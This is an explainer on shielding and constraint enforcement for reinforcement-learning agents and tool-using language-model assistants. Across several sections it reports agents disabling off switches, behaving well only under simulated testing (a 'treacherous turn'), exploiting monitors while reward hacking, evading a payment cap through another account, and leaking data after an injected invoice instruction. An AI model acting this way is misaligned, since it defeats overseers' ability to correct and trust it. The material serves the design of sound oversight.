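The original kind of shield blocks any action that could end in a violation. On an icy path, where every step carries some chance of a fall, it would block every step. Probabilistic shields use a model that gives the probability of each outcome and block only actions that are too risky. An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can.

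A fixed cut-off can leave the agent with nothing to do. If the limit is 5% and every available action carries a risk of 8%, the shield blocks them all. A popular design therefore compares each action with the safest one available and allows it if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest alternative, while a δ of 1 allows only the safest actions. The agent always has at least one allowed action.

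This design's weakness is that it judges each step separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like a path with three icy stretches, each with a 10% chance of a fall. The agent can walk around the first two but not the third, so the safest plan carries a 10% risk. Crossing the first stretch and walking around the second raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The shield allows this because it is less than double the risk of the safest plan. If the agent gets across, the same comparison applies at the second stretch, and the shield allows that crossing too. An agent that tries to cross all three stretches has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of falling. If the designer wanted a risk of at most 20%, the shield has failed, even though each step passed its test.

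Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without ever interfering with an agent that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a lever that is certain to cause an accident, and the designer tolerates accidents in half of all runs. Pulling the lever only in room A is an acceptable policy, and so is pulling it only in room B, but pulling it in both rooms causes an accident in every run. When the agent reaches for the lever in room A, the shield cannot tell from the current run what the agent would have done in room B. A shield that allows both levers can let the risk reach 100%, and a shield that blocks either one interferes with an acceptable policy. Schneider's enforcers could not control information flow for much the same reason.

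Heck and colleagues settle for shields that keep the total risk within the limit but would exceed it if they permitted anything more. Such a shield might allow the lever in room A and always block it in room B. Their program builds one from records of the agent's past choices, adding permissions one at a time and recalculating the worst-case risk after each. If the agent is already at work, new permissions must wait until the next episode, because adding them during an episode can make the overall behaviour unsafe even though every version of the shield is safe by itself.

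In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on risk, an agent trained only for reward had an unsafe outcome in 24.0% of runs. The original type of shield cut this to zero but allowed only about a fifth of the agent's choices. A shield that judged each step separately allowed all of them, so the risk stayed at 24.0%. The new shield, which grew between episodes, held the risk to 16.0% and allowed 54% of the choices. The gain depends on the agent, since the new shield was hardly more permissive than the original type for a drone that acted at random in the same world. The method also requires knowing the true probabilities from the start.

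The agent can avoid the two-room dilemma by committing beforehand to how much risk it will take in each room. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a budget for the probability of a violation. With every action, the agent also declares how much of the budget each possible next state will receive, and the average over those states may not exceed the budget it has left. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B. The shield can then block the lever in room B without interfering with the agent's plan. This shield allows only safe policies and, under certain conditions, every safe policy. The theorem of Heck and colleagues still holds, because their shields receive no such declarations. The agent does, however, have to learn how to divide up risk as well as how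 to act.

### Looking only a short way ahead

Computing a shield in advance usually means analysing every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) avoid this by analysing only the situations the agent is about to face. They tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, a program works out where both snakes could be over the next several moves and computes the risk of a collision for each exit from the next junction. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

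Each timed computation took at most a second, with a lookahead of up to 17 moves. Computing an earlier shield in advance for a comparable game, with a lookahead of 10, had taken about six hours. After training, the shielded snake won about 96% of its games and the unshielded one about 54%.

This approach does not guarantee a limit on computing time. At 20 moves the analysis still took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and near 30 moves the average exceeded ten seconds. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, therefore recommends the approach only where the agent can wait for the answer. It would suit a warehouse robot that can stop at a junction, but not a drone that has to react to a gust of wind.

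A shield with a limited lookahead also doesn't protect the agent from dangers further ahead than it looks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that chooses between two roads and then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may end in an accident. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, whether the lookahead was six steps or 75. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe.

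A longer lookahead can make an agent too cautious, because the same limit on risk then has to cover more steps. In another of their environments, an agent collects rewards close to a gravity well that may drag it in. Extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. At 200 steps, the agent was safe mainly because it hardly attempted the task.

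Designers can also reduce the computation by dividing the problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes shields for them in parallel, for agents that observe only part of their state. The largest model in the tests by Heck and colleagues had about 87,000 states, and their most demanding shield still answered about 900 queries a second on it. A model of that size can describe a drone among obstacles or an assistant's payment limits, but not everything an email might mean.

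### When nobody knows the probabilities

Reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody has a good model of the environment, but a shield is hardest to build without one. A model can be estimated from data, but small samples can give misleading estimates. If an action causes no accident in ten trials, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, yet a standard 95% confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from zero to about 31%. The upper end falls to about 3.6% after 100 accident-free trials and about 0.4% after 1,000.

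Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute such an interval for every transition in the model and build a shield that assumes the worst values within the intervals. They prove that the shield keeps the risk within the limit during training and afterwards if all the intervals contain the true values, which holds at a confidence level the designer chooses. They tested this on versions of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Their shields met the safety threshold throughout, while shields built on single estimates earned good rewards but often missed the threshold when samples were few. Each result averages only three training runs with 15 test episodes, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

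Caution about small samples can leave the method with no usable shield. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the threshold. The method also needs a simulator in which someone can try every action in every state, including the disastrous ones.

Brorholt and colleagues skip the preliminary sampling. They assume the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. The shield starts out very cautious, and a program recomputes it every 1,000 episodes using the agent's experience. However, if the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action. The agent then collects no data on it, so the estimate never narrows, even if the true risk is 10%.

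Their solution is to let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. In most of the five test environments, each with 100 repetitions, the agent committed about as many violations during training as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. But the chance that the agent ignores the shield at least once in a 100-step episode is above 99%. This is acceptable in a simulator or where accidents do little harm, but it defeats the purpose of a shield where a single accident is intolerable.

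Caution can lead an agent to a worse policy. In a test where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent settled early on a mediocre route. Because it had flown that route so often, the uncertainty about it was small, and the route looked safer than alternatives it had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

Other methods learn different parts of the safety mechanism. *ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate how much risk remains if the agent switches to a backup policy, and needs no explicit model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a model of a machine's physics, including how uncertain the model's predictions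 are, and hands control to a backup policy when necessary. The backup can be a simple controller, which is much easier to verify than the agent, but the learned model still has to be well calibrated.

### Barriers for continuous motion

A valve has two settings, but a motor can run at any speed, and nobody can list the safe speeds one by one. Engineers often use a control barrier function for such systems. This is a formula h(x) that turns the state x of the machine into a single number, positive while the machine is safely inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The rule is to keep h(x) ≥ 0, and the enforcer achieves this by limiting how fast h may fall:

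dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. It keeps h at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

For a robot moving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. The speed of approach is then −dh/dt, and the condition limits it to α times the distance. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and 0.1 metres per second at 0.2 metres.

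If the agent requests a speed that breaks the condition, the enforcer executes the closest permitted command. Suppose the agent is 2 metres from the wall and requests a speed of 3 metres per second towards it and 2 metres per second along it. The enforcer cuts the approach speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It would allow a request to approach at 0.8 metres per second without changing it. For many machines, finding the closest permitted command is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

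The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but a heavy robot needs time to brake. If it moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by only 0.1 metres per second each second, it needs 5 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 2 metres away even though its speed was within the limit. The function h has to include the stopping distance, for the same reason that the water-tank shield has to act at 94 litres. The enforcer must also update often enough. If it approved 1 metre per second and did not check again for three seconds, the robot would also hit the wall.

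Finding a suitable h is difficult. Könighofer and colleagues describe work by Cheng and co-authors that adds barrier functions to reinforcement learning and guarantees safety when the designer knows the dynamics. The barrier functions in this work must be linear, which makes them easy to compute but overly conservative, so the agent has to avoid some safe states.

### Training with an adjustable penalty

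Lagrangian training takes the opposite approach and lets the agent find out about violations by committing them. It is a standard way to solve constrained Markov decision processes. After every round of training, the algorithm adjusts λ, the penalty for each unit of cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest round, d is the budget, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under.

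Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 4 points, on which it hits something in 60% of runs, or a careful route worth 3 points with no collisions. The budget is 0.1 collisions per run, η is 0.5, λ starts at zero, and each round consists of 100 runs. For simplicity, assume the robot always learns the better route for the current penalty. The fast route remains better until λ exceeds 1.67. Each round on it raises λ by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25, so the robot takes the fast route for seven rounds and has about 420 collisions before it switches to the careful one.

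The robot doesn't stay careful, either. When there are no collisions, λ falls by 0.05 a round, and after two rounds the fast route is better again. From then on, the robot alternates between one fast round and five careful ones. This produces about 60 collisions in every 600 runs, so the robot meets the designer's budget of 0.1 on average but still has collisions in every sixth round. Real systems usually change more gradually, but the method doesn't prevent violations while λ is still adjusting.

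Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice, even though they don't guarantee safety during training. The methods also need no model, only a way to measure the harm they are meant to limit. For a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into chairs, a few hundred collisions may be acceptable if designers don't have to model the living room. Designers can also combine the two approaches. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Simão and co-authors that starts with a model of only the safety-relevant part of the environment. The agent uses this model to restrict what it tries during training, and can then learn the best policy within its limit on harm without exceeding that limit while it learns.

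## How constraints change what an agent learns

A shield that replaces an unsafe action also changes the data from which the agent learns. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the plumber $200 when only $150 of the allowance is left. The enforcer asks the user instead, the user pays the invoice by hand, and the completed task earns full reward. The learning algorithm must credit that reward to the proposed transfer, to the question that replaced it, or to both. How it assigns the credit can determine whether the agent learns to respect the cap, ignore it or work around it.

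### When the executed action differs from the proposed one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the problem with a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus one new function:

P_A(a | π, s)

Without an enforcer, the probability that action a takes effect in state s is the probability that the agent's policy π chooses a in that state. An enforcer that removes forbidden actions sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others in proportion so that they add up to one. For example, an assistant might propose paying $200 in 50% of cases, $100 in 30% and nothing in 20%. If a cap rules out $200, the assistant pays $100 in 60% of cases and nothing in 40%.

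The function depends on the whole policy, not just the action proposed at this step. The model therefore also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation, or examines the activity inside its neural network, before letting it proceed. It also covers unintended changes, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

An agent can gain reward under such a system by steering towards situations where the enforcer restricts it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The assistant would be following it if it passed a payment to the user's other assistant, which keeps its own running total. An agent can also avoid triggering the enforcer at the current step, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. For example, it might word an email so that the judge gives it a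 low score, or develop a network whose inner workings look harmless to an inspector. A learning algorithm has one of these incentives if it tends to produce such policies because they earn more reward, even if no hostility is involved.

### Why learning rules respond differently

Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards

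r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The algorithms differ in which a′ they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the enforcer would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which is what the agent would propose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes effect.

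Direct reward maximisation does without such estimates. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward, as evolution strategies do.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example that shows how much the choice of a′ can matter. In the starting state, one action earns 0.9 points and leaves the agent where it is. Another earns 1 point and leads to a second state, where the agent could earn 1 point again. But in that state a supervisor interrupts at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

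Without interruptions, always taking the 1-point action is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying put is worth 1.8. With interruptions, the first plan is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning calculates values using the best next action, even when the supervisor forces a different one, so it still values the first plan at 2 and the agent moves to the second state. Empirical Sarsa includes the forced action in its average, so the agent learns to stay where the supervisor never interrupts it.

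Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the policy that would be best without an enforcer. Neither algorithm has either of the two incentives. Direct reward maximisation has both, because a policy scores higher if it raises the total reward by getting round the enforcer.

Empirical Sarsa lies in between. It accounts for interventions at later steps, but compares actions at the current step as though each would take effect. It therefore has an incentive to steer towards less constrained situations but none to disguise its current choice. It may also never settle on a policy. In one counterexample, the enforcer intervenes only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best until the agent commits to it, then looks worse than an alternative.

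### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both places. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. The agent loses 3 points if it aborts. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

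Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
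|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| **Virtual Sarsa** | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| **Empirical Sarsa** | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| **Evolution strategy** | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The first three algorithms started with roughly this behaviour because of how the program broke ties, and then learned something worse.

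Q-learning keeps proposing to exploit, even though this almost always ends in a loss of 3 points, because it credits the executed action rather than the proposed one. When the supervisor steps in, the loss counts against aborting. The estimate for exploiting changes only when the supervisor lets the action through. This happens in about one attempt in 15, because the agent sometimes acts at random during training and so occasionally passes the simulated test. Each time the action gets through, it earns 3 points.

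Empirical Sarsa correctly predicts that it will have to abort in reality, so it stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there. It does not learn that behaving well in the simulation would let it proceed. The evolution strategy learns this, but needs orders of magnitude more training. Its policy behaves well in the simulation and then exploits the flaw in reality, where more is at stake. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn".

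They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite their low scores, because their agents openly attempt the exploit and so reveal the flaw in the reward. This benefit depends on someone reading the record of blocked actions and correcting the reward.

### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two test environments in which designers would want opposite responses to an intervention.

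In the first, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point with each step. Its path leads through a corridor where, half the time, a supervisor stops it and holds it until the episode ends. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption, but the agent should not press it.

In the second environment, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. If it drinks the whisky, 90% of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold, so it should walk around the flask.

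Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two environments where something can override the agent's choices: whisky in one and an off switch in the other. None of the algorithms did the right thing in both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't allow for the override, so they left the off switch working but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy do allow for it, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

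Leike and colleagues had seen a similar split between larger agents. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning that uses a neural network, ignored the interruptions but drank the whisky, and avoided the whisky only after the researchers gave it a Sarsa update rule. The researchers linked the difference to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about a better policy while following that one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns on-policy and still ignores interventions.

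A designer can get the right behaviour in both environments by recording the executed action when the supervisor steps in and the proposed action when the agent is drunk. Q-learning ignores an intervention if the training data contain the executed action, but treats it as part of the environment and adapts to it if they contain the proposed one. To make Rainbow indifferent to the off switch, Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it learned from the move the interruption forced, "up", instead of the move the agent had chosen, "left".

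For shields, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values, learn from the executed action. However, a designer can present an intervention as part of the world only if it depends on what the agent proposes at that step. This is true of a transfer cap but not of a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation.

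### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that neither resist nor seek interruptions. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator has to shut it down and carry it in. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors even on dry days.

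*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if it were never interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which corresponds to Empirical Sarsa, lacks it. Sarsa gains the property with a small change, in which the update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Langlois and Everitt later called this rule Virtual Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

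Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that no computer could run but that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They offer this result as a counterexample to the view that a highly intelligent reward-seeking agent must resist being switched off.

The proofs require that the agent can keep exploring, so interruptions cannot be completely reliable during learning. Orseau and Armstrong show that one sufficient schedule lets an interruption fail with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Scaling this probability down by a constant factor makes failures rarer but never rules them out. Using such a schedule for the assistant would mean deliberately letting some transfers above the cap through.

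Indifference also does not suit every interruption. If the operator switches the robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should put down its box beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Credit, punishment and dependence on the shield

A shield normally blocks an unsafe action every time the agent tries it, so the proof that Q-learning finds the best unconstrained policy no longer applies. The designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the blocked action.

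Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to treat a proposed action that a shield has replaced. In both, the agent learns from the executed action as usual. One option also credits the proposal with the reward that the substitute earned. If the assistant proposes sending $200, the shield asks the user instead, and the task earns 10 points, then the proposal is credited with 10 points too. The assistant may learn to propose forbidden transfers as a way of asking for help. This does no harm while the shield is on, but if someone removes it, the same proposal sends $200.

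The other option is to penalize the agent for proposing an unsafe action, so it can learn that the action is unsafe without ever carrying it out. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy still isn't guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions. Penalties can also make the agent too cautious. In one of their grid worlds, the only shielded agent that found the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalties.

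They also show that the usual convergence results still hold for a shielded agent if it can observe the shield's state and the shield chooses substitutes consistently. This means showing the assistant how much of the allowance is left. Otherwise the same $100 transfer would succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon for no reason the assistant could detect.

Könighofer and colleagues measured how much an agent comes to depend on its shield. They trained four versions of an agent for the two-player *Snake* game, with rewards that encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent. One version had no shield, and another had a shield that only blocked moves. The other two had shields, one strict and one lenient, that also imposed a 100-point penalty for each blocked move. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

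| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| **No shield** | 870 | 913 |
| **Shield that only blocks** | 698 | 906 |
| **Strict shield with penalties** | 776 | 919 |
| **Lenient shield with penalties** | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents did better than the unshielded one during training, but worse once the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that shields that only block moves may make it harder for an agent to learn a safe policy, because a blocked move can still look good to the agent.

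The penalties helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield penalises moves that might lead to a collision several steps later. The agent may find it harder to learn the pattern in those penalties than to learn from an actual crash.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same effect as an advantage, since a shielded agent can concentrate on the task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. This is a good trade-off if the shield is permanent. Training without a shield does not guarantee safety either. The paper's unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

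### What this means for language models

Developers of language-model agents often use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and need no table of Q-values. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses one such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, to train tool-using agents. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and an evaluator scores each attempt as a whole. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. These adjustments apply only to text the model wrote, including its tool calls, not to text the tools returned.

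If an enforcer blocked a tool call during such training, the training would credit or blame the model's proposal for whatever followed. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to settle the plumber's invoice. In four it proposes the forbidden transfer, receives a refusal and gives up, scoring 0. In two it asks the user, and in two it pays through a relative's account, and these four score 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the forbidden proposal less likely and both alternatives more likely. It doesn't favour asking the user over evading the cap unless the evaluator also checks how the model got the invoice paid.

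Training that credits proposals under a cap most resembles direct reward maximisation among the cases that Langlois and Everitt analyse. A cap that responds only to the proposed transfer works like part of the environment, and the training pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward there. Both adversarial incentives should therefore be present. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the off switch, which fits this prediction. Leike and colleagues state that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether all such methods could easily be made so.

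The theory is incomplete. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with an enforcer that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The three available actions were worth 1, 0 and −1 points. The evolution strategy learned to exploit the reversal and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa averaged −0.46. REINFORCE did worst, at −0.54, and they left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. The result may not apply to a transfer cap, which does not react to the agent's probabilities as their enforcer did.

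There is little direct evidence from language models, because experiments that train one while an enforcer blocks or replaces its tool calls are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The closest recent experiment intervenes in the reward instead. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the function that ran the tests. They penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating, or left them out of training.

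In one test, the researchers used an artificial monitor that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong one at random in 10% of cases. Cheating then earned 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, and the intervention suppressed cheating well. Real monitors did worse because the model learned to exploit their systematic errors, and it more often learned to evade the interventions that suppressed cheating most strongly. Including easier problems also reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts then succeeded more often. This suggests that an enforcer should leave the agent a permitted way to succeed, such as asking the user.

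Other recent work adds an enforcer to an already trained model, which can still adapt within a task because it reads the enforcer's messages. In tests of *LEANGUARD*, telling the agent which rule it had broken and giving it a hint reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls. Four of the five models also completed more tasks than they did after a bare refusal. *MENTOR* (2026) also returns advice when it blocks a call, but small models may not follow it, so *MENTOR* offers a second method that sets the probability of unsafe tool names and values to zero while the model writes the call. The model then cannot propose the forbidden action, so it has no refusal to interpret.

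### Agents that keep learning in use

The simplest way to stop an agent from learning to get around an enforcer is to add the enforcer after training ends. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions are easy to add to a finished policy and that the real difficulty arises when an agent is constantly learning. Deployed agents can keep learning through further training and saved notes, and each of these routes needs its own rules.

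If developers leave records of blocked actions out of further training, the assistant can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it proposes 100 payments to new recipients, ten of the requests are fraudulent, and the enforcer blocks exactly those ten. The remaining records contain 90 payments to new recipients and no fraud, so an assistant trained on them would learn that such payments are always safe. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes, or otherwise adjusting the training examples, is likely to introduce a bias.

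It is better to record the proposed action, the executed action and the reason for the block separately, so that developers can choose which of them the update should use. Developers can also test each new version in a simulator with the enforcer switched off. Könighofer and colleagues did this every 10,000 training steps and saw how the agent's dependence on the shield developed. If an assistant proposed more forbidden actions after an update, that would be a reason to return to the previous version.

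The assistant might also save the note "transfers above the cap fail, but the relative's account works" and use the workaround in every later session. An enforcer can check each note first, and some rules for this are simple to apply:

- The assistant may save a preference that the user typed but not a claim that appeared only in an incoming email.
- Notes about payments may contain only a recipient, an amount and a date.
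- Any note that would change how the assistant handles money needs the user's approval and expires after a month.

The first of these rules works only if the system tracks where each piece of text came from. It would stop someone from using an invoice to plant the note "this plumber's invoices are always fine", but the assistant could still draw the same conclusion itself after ten genuine invoices, so the restriction to fixed fields is also useful. Free text is much harder to control, because only a judge can decide whether a sentence describes a way round the cap.

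Forbidding all notes about blocked actions would avoid that problem, but the assistant would then repeat the same forbidden requests every day. The enforcer could instead give the assistant the current rules and the remaining allowance at the start of each session, so that the assistant could comply without keeping its own record of what the enforcer lets through.

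## Enforcing rules on language-model agents that use tools

A language model produces only text, so to pay the plumber, the assistant's model writes a structured request that names the transfer tool, a recipient and an amount. The software around the model, called the agent framework, reads the request, calls the bank and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An enforcer can check the request before the framework calls the bank.

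### Checking a single tool call

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules and a program that enforces them in LangChain, a widely used agent framework. The program intercepts the function that moves the agent from one step to the next. It can apply a rule before a tool call runs, after the result comes back, or when the agent finishes its task.

Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and an enforcement action. The transfer cap would look like this:

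```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check
    exceeds_daily_cap
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is any proposed transfer. The conditions describe the forbidden case, and AgentSpec takes the enforcement action only if all of them are true. This rule has one condition, a function called `exceeds_daily_cap`, which a programmer has to write. It returns "true" if the transfer would take the recipient's total for the day above $500. AgentSpec gives such functions the user's request and the history of the current run. That history doesn't include transfers from earlier runs that day, so the function also needs a stored total.

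A rule can use four kinds of enforcement action:

- `user_inspection` asks the user, and the call proceeds only if the user agrees.
- `stop` ends the task.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and lets it plan a different action.

The choice changes what the rule guarantees. With `user_inspection`, the rule forbids only transfers above $500 that the user hasn't approved. With `stop`, the cap is absolute, but the assistant also abandons the rest of the task, such as telling the plumber when to expect the money. Self-examination leaves the correction to the model that proposed the violation. That may be enough to fix a mistake, but it offers little protection against a model searching for a way around the cap.

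Some systems apply rules at more points. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates IBM's agent CUGA on a healthcare scenario. CUGA applies rules at five points: it screens the user's request before planning, adds instructions to the model's prompt, guides the use of each tool, asks a person to approve risky calls, and filters the final answer. The approval step can stop a call, while the prompt instructions can only make a bad call less likely. Kaptein and colleagues make this distinction more generally, saying that an instruction in a prompt changes how often an agent breaks a rule but doesn't block the action when it does.

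Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on several kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these. In 58 of the other 89, the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or about 91%. Most of the misses involved side channels, where a program reveals a secret indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. The researchers, acting as the user, judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.

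In a test with an agent that directs a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Waiting for a user to answer can take much longer.

### Rules over histories

Enforcing the transfer cap requires only a running total, but a rule against leaks may depend on how one event led to another. Suppose the assistant reads the user's lab report, opens an invoice from an unknown sender and then proposes emailing that sender. Each step is ordinary by itself, but the invoice may contain an instruction to send back whatever the assistant has just read.

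Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, catch such cases by recording which events may have influenced which others. (The paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, and the system is called FORGE in the October revision.) The record is a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A message from the model depends on every message in the history the model received, and a tool's result depends on the message that requested it. The method deliberately draws extra arrows, which may block some actions needlessly, because a missing arrow can hide a violation.

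The designer writes the rules in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule states the conditions under which a new fact follows from known ones. In words, the rules for this example are:

- An event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event.
- An event is sensitive if it comes from a private file or depends on a sensitive event.
- The enforcer denies any email to an outside recipient that is both tainted and sensitive.

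The first two rules are recursive, so the labels spread along the arrows through chains of any length. The invoice is tainted and the lab report is sensitive. The model's next message depends on both, and the proposed email depends on that message, so the email inherits both labels and FORGE blocks it.

To reach this verdict, FORGE suspends the call and finds the message that produced it. It waits until the graph contains everything that message depends on, adds facts about the call and the authenticated user, and evaluates the rules. If one rule allows the call and another denies it, FORGE denies the call. If no rule applies, it uses a default. The agent receives an explanation with each refusal and can try something else.

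The graph is more precise than a chronological log when several agents work at once. Suppose one assistant reads a medical bill while another, working separately, writes to the plumber. In a log, the bill comes before the email, so a rule against sending email after reading the bill would block it. In the graph, no arrows lead from the bill to the email, so the email can go out. If the first assistant had sent the second a message after reading the bill, arrows would connect the two events and the rule would apply.

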